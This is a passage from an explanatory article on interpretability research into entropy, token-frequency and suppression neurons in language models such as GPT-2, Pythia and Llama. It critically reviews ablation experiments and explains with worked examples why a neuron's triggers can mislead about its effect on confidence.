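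This is good evidence of what the neuron does, but it reveals little about what activates it. Any neuron that flattened predictions would raise the loss on correct ones and lower it on confident errors, whatever activated it. The pattern does suggest that 11.2378 is not an error detector, because it is also active on many correct predictions.

### Repeated text

Induction was a clearer trigger. In induction, a model continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the context. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token input. GPT-2 Small can copy from the first half when predicting the second, so its average loss and entropy fall sharply there. Four of the six entropy neurons also changed their average activation substantially in the second half, and the changes were among the largest of any neurons in the last layer.

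They then clipped each neuron's activation in the second half to its average in the first half. Clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Entropy is already low during a repeat, so the absolute drop was small. Still, the neuron evidently reduced the confidence that copying produces.

Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 had the opposite effect, slightly raising the entropy. Both neurons also become more active during the repeat, so their extra activity must have made the model a little more confident. Neurons that fire under the same conditions and write to the effective null space can therefore have opposite effects on confidence. The formula for the length of the residual stream implies that the direction of the effect depends on whether a neuron's output points along or against the existing residual stream.

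Text rarely repeats a sequence of 100 tokens, so Stolfo and colleagues also collected 1,000 web passages in which a run of six tokens occurs twice. The neurons' activations changed less in these passages than in the artificial repeats, and clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

Another neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repeat and then becomes less active. It also raises entropy. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this is useful because the start of an apparent repeat is ambiguous. If "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier, a second "Mr." might introduce Smith again or someone else. A six-token repeat is short enough for the neuron to stay active throughout. Someone reading its top passages would have to notice both that the text repeats and how far into the repeat the neuron fires.

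### Tracing the trigger to attention heads

Models carry out induction with attention heads called induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that came after it last time. To test whether these heads drive the entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues switched them off by forcing them to attend only to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Many heads attend mostly to that token when inactive, so this puts a head close to its natural inactive state.

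They did this to the three heads in GPT-2 Small that scored highest on a test of induction: L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9. As controls they used six heads from the same two layers that also attend mostly to the BOS token but don't perform induction. Switching off L5H1 cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 during the repeat from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching off all three heads together brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first half of the text. Switching off the control heads had little effect.

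The induction heads had a significant effect on five of the six entropy neurons. One of these heads, L5H1, raises the activation of neuron 11.2870 on the first few tokens of the repeat and lowers it afterwards. Earlier work found that L5H1 specializes in long repeats, which might explain how the neuron can respond to the beginning of one.

An induction head could affect the neuron by passing on which token to copy, or only by signalling that a repeat is under way. To separate these, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average output over the second half of the inputs. The average should keep what all repeats have in common and remove information about the particular token. With L5H1's output averaged this way, neuron 11.2378 had an activation of about 8, so the average preserved roughly four of the five units of activation lost when the head was off. Most of L5H1's influence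 therefore seems to come from a general signal that induction has occurred.

The signal isn't enough on its own, though. When Stolfo and colleagues put the same average outputs into the first half of the text, where nothing repeats, the activations barely changed. They speculate that later components combine the signal with another one, perhaps from heads that detect duplicate tokens, and activate the neurons only when both are present. Their measurements of direct contributions also point to intermediate steps. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution to the activation was not strong and often had the wrong sign. Head L11H8 and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 contributed much more. The full path from the induction heads to the neurons remains unknown.

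In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same connection in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents placed in its prompt. The answers often copy from a document without repeating a long passage exactly. In the models they examined, most of the 15 last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar were more active when induction heads were more active. Ablating the top five induction heads typically reduced the size of these neurons' activations in all three models tested, while ablating five random heads made almost no difference. Ablating 30 low-LogitVar neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same block left it almost unchanged.

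These results make it unlikely that the link is limited to artificial repeats or to GPT-2. However, Kuleshova and colleagues selected neurons by LogitVar alone, so some of them may not work through the normalization. They also found that ablating induction heads raised the models' entropy overall, even though it made the entropy neurons less active. The neurons therefore offset only part of the confidence that the heads add by copying.

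In all the experiments that switch heads off, the entropy neurons could be responding to lower confidence instead of a missing repeat signal, because a model without its induction heads is less sure of the next token. The averaging test on L5H1 is some evidence against this, since an average output can't point to the correct token. But the other induction heads were still working and could have kept the model confident.

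### Selective for an internal state

Someone defending the usual way of interpreting neurons could argue that entropy neurons are not an exception, because they respond selectively to a state of the model, such as "copying is under way", rather than to a topic. Researchers would then only need to describe the trigger better.

At least some of these neurons are selective, as the objection says. A person reading long enough passages could notice that 11.2378 tends to fire on words that have appeared before. The lack of a shared subject among its top passages doesn't make its trigger diffuse. Repetition probably isn't the whole trigger, since Stolfo and colleagues also saw bursts of activation on ordinary web text, as in the "Mes" example. "The model is very confident" might describe both cases, but they did not test that description, and nobody could check it by reading the passages, because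 it depends on what the model predicts.

Neurons that fire on the same text can have opposite effects. Neuron 11.2378 fires on repeated text and lowers the model's confidence in the copied token, although its trigger would suggest that it helps the model copy. Neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 fire in the same circumstances and raise that confidence slightly. Neurons that shift predictions toward or away from common tokens also respond to repeats. Even a perfect description of the internal state that activates a neuron would not show which of these effects it has.

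If anything, the objection strengthens the case against inferring a neuron's role from its triggers, because a clear trigger can lead an interpreter to a confident wrong answer, while a diffuse one gives them no answer. Someone who sees clearly that neuron 11.2378 fires during copying is more likely to get its effect backwards than someone who doesn't.

### Copying a falsehood from the prompt

If entropy neurons reduce a model's confidence in copied text, they might also influence whether it copies at all. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. They recorded how each model completed a statement such as "Paris is the capital of", then put a false version before it to make the prompt "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They classified "Italy" as following the prompt, "France" as following the model's stored knowledge,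 and any other answer as neither. For each query, they used the three false answers that the model gave the lowest probability, since it was unlikely to have learned them. The model always output its most likely token, to avoid randomness from sampling.

They then mean-ablated a model's selected entropy neurons together and counted the answers whose source changed. For comparison, they ablated 100 random sets of other neurons, each as large as the entropy set. The table gives the results, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

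| Model | Answers that changed source | Percentile among random sets | Stored knowledge → prompt | Neither → prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

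Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons limit copying from the context, but the effect is small, with at most one answer in 100 changing source. They also write that entropy neurons rank in the top 1% of the control distribution across models, but their figures support this only for Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B. In Mistral-7B, about one in 11 random sets of neurons had at least as large an effect.

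The direction of the changes only partly supports the conclusion. In four of the five models, ablating entropy neurons made answers that had followed neither the prompt nor stored knowledge more likely to follow the prompt than ablating random neurons did. But a conflict between the two sources matters most when the model would otherwise have answered from stored knowledge. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons moved fewer of those answers to the prompt than ablating random neurons did. Only Mistral-7B showed a sizeable shift from stored knowledge to the prompt, and it showed none among answers that had followed neither source.

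The results also depend heavily on the value that replaces the activations. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to three standard deviations above their average changed the source of 99.5% of answers, compared with 0.5% at the average and 0.9% at three standard deviations below. Mistral-7B was most sensitive at the low end, where 11.1% changed. In GPT-2, 93.8% changed when Tighidet and colleagues used each neuron's most common activation, but only 0.2% when they used its median. It is unclear why two supposedly typical values would give such different results.

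The 99.5% is consistent with the conclusion but isn't strong evidence for it. The rates for Llama-3-8B imply that most of its answers followed the prompt before any ablation, so nearly all of those must have stopped doing so. This setting turns the neurons up instead of off, so the hypothesis predicts less copying. But the score would be the same if the extreme activations broke the model and it produced nonsense, which counts as following neither source. Tighidet and colleagues don't report which answers replaced the originals at this setting.

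A further difficulty is that entropy neurons should rarely change an answer by changing the model's confidence. These neurons are in the last layer, so they can affect only the prediction at their own position. Changing the normalization scale makes that prediction more or less confident but generally does not change which token is most likely, and the models in this experiment always output the most likely token. Models with LayerNorm add a learned constant after the division, so changing the scale can occasionally reorder tokens. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm, which has no such constant. In those two models, the changed answers must therefore come from the neurons' direct effects on particular logits, which an ideal entropy neuron would not have.

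The experiment might have found a different kind of effect if the models had sampled their answers, because a neuron that lowers confidence in the copied token would then make copying less frequent without changing the ranking. Every prompt in the study also combines a repeat with a conflict, so a neuron that responds only to repetition would look the same as one that responds to the conflict. Including prompts that repeat a true statement would help distinguish them. The study is weak evidence that the selected neurons can change a small number of close decisions, and it doesn't establish that their role is to manage conflicts between sources.

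### How much of a model's confidence do they explain?

So far "confidence" has meant how concentrated the next-token distribution is. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, call the spread of a model's predictions "uncertainty" and reserve "confidence" for the model's belief that its answer is correct. A model can have high uncertainty without low confidence, for instance when it spreads its probability over many wordings of the same opinion. Stolfo and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no precise definition of confidence and that entropy is only a rough proxy for it.

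These neurons explain only part of a model's behaviour, even for next-token entropy. Losing them was not enough to explain why GPT-2 models without LayerNorm are overconfident, and Baroni and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to more complex causes. Stolfo and colleagues expect that other components also regulate confidence.

Entropy neurons may also not explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they came from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar among the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms. Base and post-trained models shared most of these neurons, with very similar weight statistics. The paper's conclusion that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence goes too far, because the comparison covers only weights. Further training could leave a neuron's output weights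 unchanged and still change how often it fires, or what else is in the residual stream when it does.

The link is weaker still for verbal confidence, where a user asks the model how sure it is and the model replies with a number or a phrase. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered a trivia question and then rated its confidence. Adding vectors to the residual stream at the newline just after the answer raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Adding them at the position that produces the rating also worked, but only in later layers. Transplanting activity at the newline from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating. The model seems to assess its answer soon after giving it and retrieve the assessment when it needs a rating.

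The assessment contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activity at the newline explained 38%. Intervening at the position that generates the answer's first token did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that they have found the upstream source of the confidence signals that entropy neurons act on, but this is a conjecture because they did not measure any entropy neurons.

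The architecture gives a separate reason to doubt that entropy neurons have much to do with these ratings. Later positions get information from earlier ones only through attention, and no attention follows the last layer's MLP block. Whatever a last-layer neuron writes while the model is producing its answer can therefore influence a later rating only by changing which answer tokens the model outputs. The neuron could act again when the model produces the rating, but making that prediction less confident would spread probability over more of the possible ratings. Sampled ratings would become more random, but "fairly sure" would not become more likely than "certain" if it wasn't already.

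A general control on confidence would also not easily explain why stated confidence depends so much on how the question is asked. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain scenarios when it described its confidence in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it gave a number. In the numeric version it tended to choose 5, the top of the scale, whatever the scenario. A neuron that only rescales logits could strengthen or weaken this preference, but something else has to produce it.

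The last layer may still contribute to inflated confidence ratings. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced these ratings in two 3-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, to a small set of MLP blocks and attention heads, mostly in middle and late layers. The set includes the last MLP block of both models, where entropy neurons sit. On one set of questions, replacing the outputs of the ten highest-ranked components with averages reduced the ratings' calibration error from 0.492 to 0.295 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama-3.2.

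To find these components, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the average logits of high ratings (70 to 99) and low ratings (0 to 30). Adding the same amount to every logit leaves this gap unchanged, but rescaling the logits changes it. An entropy neuron that shrank all the logits would therefore shrink the gap and appear to make the model less inclined to give high ratings, even if the top-ranked rating stayed the same. Because Zhao and colleagues removed whole blocks, we can't tell from their results whether entropy neurons contribute to the effect or whether other neurons in the same block raise the high numbers directly.

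## Token frequency neurons: moving predictions toward or away from common tokens

Entropy neurons change a model's confidence by rescaling the logits from the rest of the model. Stolfo and colleagues also discovered last-layer neurons, which they called token frequency neurons, that change confidence by favouring common tokens over rare ones or the reverse. On ordinary text, the one they studied most closely moves predictions closer to the token frequencies of the training text, even though its output weights suppress common tokens, which should have the opposite effect.

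### What a model predicts when it knows little

The unigram distribution, P_freq, gives each token's share of a corpus. If "the" made up 4% of the tokens, its unigram probability would be 0.04 whatever the preceding text. When the context reveals nothing about the next token, no prediction has a lower average loss than this distribution. A model that predicts some other distribution Q pays an extra loss of

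D_KL(P_freq ‖ Q) = Σ P_freq(w) log [P_freq(w) / Q(w)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and becomes large when Q gives very little probability to tokens that are common in the corpus.

Stolfo and colleagues studied Pythia 410M, whose training corpus, the Pile, was public. Across 10,000 tokens, the entropy of the model's predictions correlated negatively with their KL divergence from the unigram distribution. When the model was less confident, its predictions tended to be closer to the token frequencies.

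That is weak evidence that an uncertain model falls back on the unigram distribution. A confident prediction gives almost no probability to most common tokens, so its divergence from the unigram distribution is large whatever the model is confident about. Flattening the prediction towards a uniform distribution would usually also reduce this divergence at first.

### The frequency direction

To find neurons that act through token frequency, Stolfo and colleagues needed a direction that represents it. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over the vocabulary:

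v_w = log P_freq(w) − mean(log P_freq)

This frequency direction, v, has one entry per vocabulary token, so it lies in logit space, not in the residual stream. Adding c × v to the logits multiplies each token's probability by P_freq(w)^c, and softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another. Their entries in v differ by ln 100, or about 4.6. Adding 0.2 times the frequency direction raises the common token's logit by 0.92 relative to the rare token's, which multiplies the odds of the common token against the rare one by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. If each token started with a probability of 50%, the common one would now have about 72% and the rare one 28%, whereas an ideal entropy neuron would have left them equal.

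In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a matching direction in the residual stream of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The unembedding maps this direction to approximate token log-frequencies, which account for 75% to 92% of the variance in the actual log-frequencies. How far a prediction extends along the direction gives λ, an exponent on the unigram distribution. At λ = 1 the unigram distribution contributes at full strength, at 0 it contributes nothing, and below 0 it favours rare tokens.

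Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and it jumped back up when they inserted a different article partway through. This is better evidence for the fallback than the correlation with entropy, because the shuffled passages have the same tokens and length as the originals and lack only usable information about what comes next.

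### Testing which neurons act through it

The test for token frequency neurons resembles the one for entropy neurons, but it holds the frequency component of the logits fixed instead of the normalization scale. Let z be the original logits and z′ the logits after mean-ablating a neuron. Stolfo and colleagues then put back whatever the ablation changed along v:

z̃ = z′ + [(z · v − z′ · v) / ‖v‖²] × v

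The corrected logits z̃ have the same component along v as the original logits z, but keep every other change from the ablation. The direct effect (DE) here is the average absolute change in loss from z to z̃, and the total effect (TE) is defined as it was for entropy neurons. If a neuron acts only along the frequency direction, the correction undoes the ablation completely and the direct effect is zero. As before, 1 − DE/TE roughly measures the share of the neuron's effect that goes through this direction.

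In the last layer of Pythia 410M, a few neurons had a substantial share of their effect on the loss through the frequency component. Ablating them also changed the output's KL divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. For five selected neurons, restoring the frequency component after ablation clearly reduced the effect on the loss.

The test detects any change along v, whatever its cause. A neuron that shrinks every logit also shrinks the part of the prediction along v, so an entropy neuron can score above zero without writing anything related to frequency. A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron's own output weights favour or suppress common tokens, and checking this requires looking at the weights as well.

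### Neuron 23.417

Neuron 23.417, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, is the main example. When Stolfo and colleagues ablated it, the model's predictions on tokens it had predicted correctly tended to become more confident and move further from the unigram distribution. The ablation also lowered the loss on these tokens. The neuron therefore normally makes these predictions less confident and closer to the unigram distribution, which slightly raises the loss.

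Despite this, the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, rather than the reverse, because the projection of its output weights onto the frequency direction is negative.

The two findings are compatible if the model gives common tokens too much probability to begin with. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, where the common one makes up 80% of the corpus, and a neuron that subtracts 0.5 of the frequency direction. Since the common token is four times as frequent, this halves its odds. The result depends on what the model would otherwise have predicted:

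| Probability of the common token | KL divergence from unigram | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.14 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.31 |
| 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.46 | 0.69 → 0.64 |

In the first row, the neuron's update moves the prediction closer to the unigram distribution and makes it less confident, while in the second row the same update moves the prediction further from that distribution and makes it more confident.

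With a full vocabulary, the condition is similar. As a small amount c of v enters the logits, the divergence changes at the rate

Σ P_model(w) v_w − Σ P_freq(w) v_w

Suppressing common tokens reduces the divergence when this difference is positive, meaning that the tokens the model predicts are, on average, more common than tokens drawn from the corpus. The output weights don't show whether this is the case, so someone who correctly read the weights of 23.417 as suppressing common tokens could still mistake the direction of its effect on the model's confidence.

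Stolfo and colleagues infer from the neuron's behaviour that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, but they did not measure this bias. The behaviour may have a simpler explanation, because the plotted results cover only correct predictions, and the tokens a model predicts correctly are probably often common ones, such as punctuation and function words. A model that correctly gives a comma 95% probability is far above the comma's unigram probability without being biased. Training should also remove most of an overall bias on the training text, because shifting probability away from over-predicted common tokens would lower the loss.

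The bias might still exist in the rest of the network, with neurons such as 23.417 correcting it. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They found that last-layer outlier dimensions, which take extreme values on most inputs, implement a heuristic of constantly predicting frequent words. Models can block this heuristic when it doesn't suit the context by putting counterbalancing weight on the remaining dimensions. A neuron that suppresses common tokens could be part of this counterweight, but the evidence is about dimensions, not neuron 23.417.

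The neuron also fits poorly with *The Direction of Ignorance*. Liu and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons are one of several kinds of component that write to the unigram direction, and that a neuron pulls the prediction towards the unigram distribution if it raises λ and pushes it away if it lowers λ. They confirmed this for the direction itself in Llama-3.2-3B, where raising λ from −0.5 to 1.5 brought predictions steadily closer to the unigram distribution on average. If 23.417 lowers λ, it should push predictions away from the unigram distribution, but it does the opposite.

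Part of the answer may be that the rule holds on average, while the effect in any one context depends on the starting prediction. The two measurements also differ, since Stolfo and colleagues' projection compares the logits a neuron produces with v, whereas λ comes from a projection inside the residual stream. Because the unembedding stretches some directions more than others, a neuron can be negative on one measure and positive on the other. Liu and colleagues report no measurement of neuron 23.417 that would resolve this, but their Llama result suggests that suppressing common tokens won't generally bring a model closer to the unigram distribution.

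### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues also tested six token frequency neurons on the repeated sequences they had used for entropy neurons. Four of the six, including 23.417, became much more active in the second half of the sequence, where Pythia 410M could copy from the first half.

They then clipped each neuron's activation to its average over the first half. For neuron 23.417 and two others, this raised the entropy of the predictions significantly compared with clipping ten random neurons. So the extra activity of 23.417 during a repeat makes the model more confident, although on ordinary text the neuron makes correct predictions less confident.

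Clipping neuron 23.417 slightly raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted well and lowered it by more on tokens that it predicted badly. The neuron therefore helps a little when copying is right and does more harm when copying is wrong. Entropy neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small has the opposite pattern on repeats.

The second row of the table suggests a reason, though nobody has tested it. During a repeat, the model already favours the token it is copying, and common tokens may be the main competitors. Suppressing them leaves more probability for the copied token whenever that token is rarer than the alternatives. The neuron's output weights would then do the same thing in both settings, but to different predictions.

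An intervention can therefore also mislead if it is tested on only one kind of text. Someone who tested neuron 23.417 only on repeats would conclude that it makes the model more confident, which is wrong for correct predictions on ordinary text.

### Other models

The same test found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, where up to about 60% of the effect went through the frequency direction. In Pythia 1B, ablating these neurons changed the KL divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a much larger effect, so token frequency neurons may matter less there.

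Some neurons in both models had clearly negative scores. If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.02 in total but by 0.03 with the frequency component held fixed, its score is 1 − 0.03/0.02, or −0.5. Such a neuron has two effects that partly cancel. For example, it might raise the logit of a correct rare word while also promoting common tokens in general.

The evidence comes from three models, none with much more than a billion parameters. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so the GPT-2 result depends on token frequencies that Stolfo and colleagues estimated from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, an open imitation of that data. Distance from the unigram distribution, like entropy, is also only a rough proxy for confidence. A model may give a comma more probability than other tokens because the context makes a comma almost certain, or because the context provides little information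 and commas are common.

### Follow-up work

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ablation test, on the original neurons or in a newer model. The nearest work on individual neurons looks at rare tokens. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) mean-ablated last-layer neurons and measured the change in loss on rare English words. In Pythia 410M, 1.7% of the neurons were especially influential, and some boosted rare tokens while others suppressed them. Their later paper, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), found a similar group of about 1% in Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes. The group did not appear when they repeated the analysis on more common tokens.

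These neurons may overlap with token frequency neurons, but the selection doesn't require it. A neuron that promotes a few rare medical terms could have a large effect on rare-token loss without shifting the balance between common and rare tokens in general. The experiments can't distinguish the two kinds of neuron without a step that holds the frequency component fixed.

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) intervened on the frequency direction itself. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, they removed it from the last layer of Llama 3 8B to try to improve accuracy on tasks where the model tends to give common answers instead of correct ones. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 11.5% to 19.8%, but accuracy at forming acronyms fell from 12.8% to 6.7%, and they list the method among their failures.

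Liu and colleagues had more success with a gentler change. Reducing λ to 65% of its usual value raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 87.7% to 89.4%. But only two of the nine models tested improved significantly, even though the researchers picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. Both interventions change the whole network's contribution along the direction, so we can't tell from them how much comes from token frequency neurons.

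## Suppression neurons: lowering the probability of particular tokens

Token frequency neurons shift the balance between common and rare tokens across the whole vocabulary, whereas each suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small group of related tokens, such as years or tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. The suppression neurons that researchers have examined tend to fire when a token from their group is likely to come next, so their top-activating passages make them look as if they raise those logits.

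### Sorting neurons by their effect on the vocabulary

The product W_U w_out lists a neuron's approximate direct effect on the logit of each vocabulary token, per unit of activation. Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of this list, using its variance and two less familiar statistics:

skew = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

Here z is the effect on one token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects over the vocabulary. Skew measures how lopsided the list is. Cubing keeps the sign, so a few very negative effects give a negative skew and a few very positive ones give a positive skew. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. (Avrahamy and colleagues use the other common convention, which subtracts 3 so that a bell curve scores zero.)

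| Kind of neuron | Shape of the list | Example from GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises integers from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens containing an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space, lowers the rest |

Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of 300 year tokens by 1 and does not change the logits of GPT-2's other 49,957 tokens. Its skew is about −13 and its kurtosis about 166. Real neurons also have small, scattered effects on other tokens. If these effects add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, the kurtosis drops to about 26. At 0.2 it drops to about 6, which is below the cutoff of 10 that Gurnee and colleagues used in some of their analyses. The neuron's average effect on years is the same in all three cases, so a kurtosis cutoff can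 miss a suppression neuron that also has diffuse effects. Kurtosis does not help find partition neurons, since a neuron that raises half the vocabulary's logits by 1 and lowers the other half's by 1 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

A neuron with high kurtosis strongly affects only a few tokens, but those tokens may have nothing in common. To check for a common theme, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests to measure how much of the variation in a neuron's effects was explained by labels such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals". They applied these tests to universal neurons, the small minority with a close counterpart in models trained from other random starting points. Many had a very clear interpretation, and almost all of those in later layers were one of the three kinds in the table.

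The labels are harder to apply to gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B raises the probability of "when" through a negative activation. Its output weights point away from "when", so the skew test would presumably classify it as a suppression neuron, even though it promotes the token. Gerstner and Schütze used the labels to choose their case studies in OLMo-7B, mostly picking the neurons with the highest kurtosis.

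### Neurons that suppress years

Gurnee and colleagues found that the year-suppressing neurons in GPT-2 Medium fire far more often when the next token is actually a year, which they defined as any integer from 1700 to 2050.

If the rest of the network gives years a combined probability of 0.60, the odds of a year are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. A suppression neuron that lowers the logit of every year by 1 multiplies these odds by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. This reduces the odds to 0.55 and the probability to 0.36. A year is still much more likely here than at a random point in the text, where the probability might be under 1%. So across a large body of text, high activation is correlated with years, although the neuron makes a year less likely each time it fires.

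Medical researchers face the same problem. People who take blood-pressure tablets tend to have higher blood pressure than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the tablets to those who need them. Anyone who looked only at who takes the tablets might conclude that they raise blood pressure, and more data of the same kind would make that mistake look better supported. The same is true of collecting more passages that activate a year neuron. The neuron's output weights show the direction of its effect immediately.

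The weights indicate a neuron's effect most reliably in the last layer. For neurons one or two layers earlier, later components might reinforce or cancel the direct effect, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test this by ablating suppression neurons.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), ablated universal neurons and found that the model's output distribution changed substantially. But the experiment removed all kinds of universal neurons together, so it provides little evidence about suppression neurons in particular. Layer-by-layer ablation also had a far larger effect in the first layer than in deeper ones. The evidence for what suppression neurons do therefore comes mainly from their weights, and this evidence is good in the last layer but weaker in earlier ones.

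### Why would a model both promote and suppress the same tokens?

GPT-2 Medium has several neurons that promote years and several that suppress them, although weaker promotion could apparently achieve the same result. The activation function may partly explain why the model has both. GeLU's output is never more than slightly negative, so a GPT-2 neuron can add its output weights to the residual stream but can barely subtract them. If earlier neurons have promoted years too strongly, a later MLP block can correct this only with neurons whose output weights point in the opposite direction.

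Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Under their ensemble hypothesis, the activation of each promoting or suppressing neuron is a noisy estimate of whether a year is coming, and the neurons' errors are partly independent. Together, the neurons would produce a more reliable and better calibrated probability than any one of them could.

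Averaging four estimates with errors of the same size halves the typical error if the errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if they are identical. Calibration depends on how often years actually follow. In the earlier example, suppose a year follows in 36% of such contexts. Lowering its probability from 0.60 to 0.36 then reduces the average loss on the question "year or not?" from 0.77 to 0.65. If a year follows 60% of the time, the same change raises the loss from 0.67 to 0.79. The suppression reduces the loss only if years follow less than about 48% of the time.

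Two parts of the hypothesis were observed directly: the weights show that both kinds of neuron exist for the same tokens, and the activations show that the suppression neurons fire more when one of those tokens follows. The rest is conjecture. Gurnee and colleagues describe the idea that the neurons respond to plausible but uncertain years as an intuition, and they did not measure how independent the errors are or whether removing the neurons makes the model's year predictions less calibrated. They found that very few neurons with similar triggers are literal duplicates. That fits the ensemble hypothesis, but also another explanation they offer, that such neurons respond to the same common feature and to different rare ones.

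Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested part of the idea with the word ending "-ing". They built a balanced set of passages, each with 24 tokens of context, in which the next token either was or wasn't "ing". They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from the neurons' activations whether "ing" came next. Probes that used several neurons were more accurate than any probe that used only one. With enough prediction neurons, the probes were also more accurate than the model itself.

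These probe results are only weak evidence for an ensemble. A probe with more inputs will usually do at least as well as a probe with one, even if the model never combines those inputs in the same way. The comparison with the model is also uneven if the model's accuracy was measured on predicting the exact next token, because the probe only had to choose between two classes. The probes also learned their own weights for each neuron and ignored w_out, so they tested what can be predicted from the activations rather than how the neurons affect the model's output.

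The experiment shows why it is risky to infer a neuron's role from what activates it. The best single-neuron probes came from suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model. So the neurons whose activations best predicted "ing" were ones whose output weights lower the logit of "ing".

If suppression neurons respond to evidence that earlier layers have built up, they may help explain why later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. Removing a neuron that promotes years would weaken the evidence for a year. Later neurons that suppress years would then be less active, so the probability of a year would fall by less than the removed neuron had contributed.

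### Early neurons that erase the current token

Some neurons near the start of the network also lower the probability of the tokens that activate them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found them in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero, and the researchers only had to record which tokens activated each neuron.

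A neuron counted as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time when the current token belonged to a particular small group, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. These criteria ignored the beginning-of-sequence token, which activates many neurons. The groups usually consisted of variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors among its roughly 2.4 million neurons.

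Voita and colleagues then multiplied each detector's output weights by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes most and which it suppresses most. Earlier work had usually looked only at the most promoted tokens. The "school" detector, in layer 10, promotes tokens that could plausibly follow "school", such as "district", "girl" and "boy", and suppresses "school", "School" and "schools". A "weather" detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". More than 80% of token detectors have updates that point away from the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half if the updates were random, though the triggers aren't always among the most suppressed tokens.

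The "school" detector and the year neurons have similar-looking output weights, but they probably serve different purposes. The residual stream starts as an encoding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. OPT and GPT-2 use the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them, so if the encoding of "school" stayed in the residual stream until the end, it would tend to raise the logit of "school" as the next token. Voita and colleagues conclude that token detectors explicitly remove this leftover information, rather than relying on later updates to obscure it. The year neurons act near the output and lower the logit of a candidate for the next token, which usually isn't the current token.

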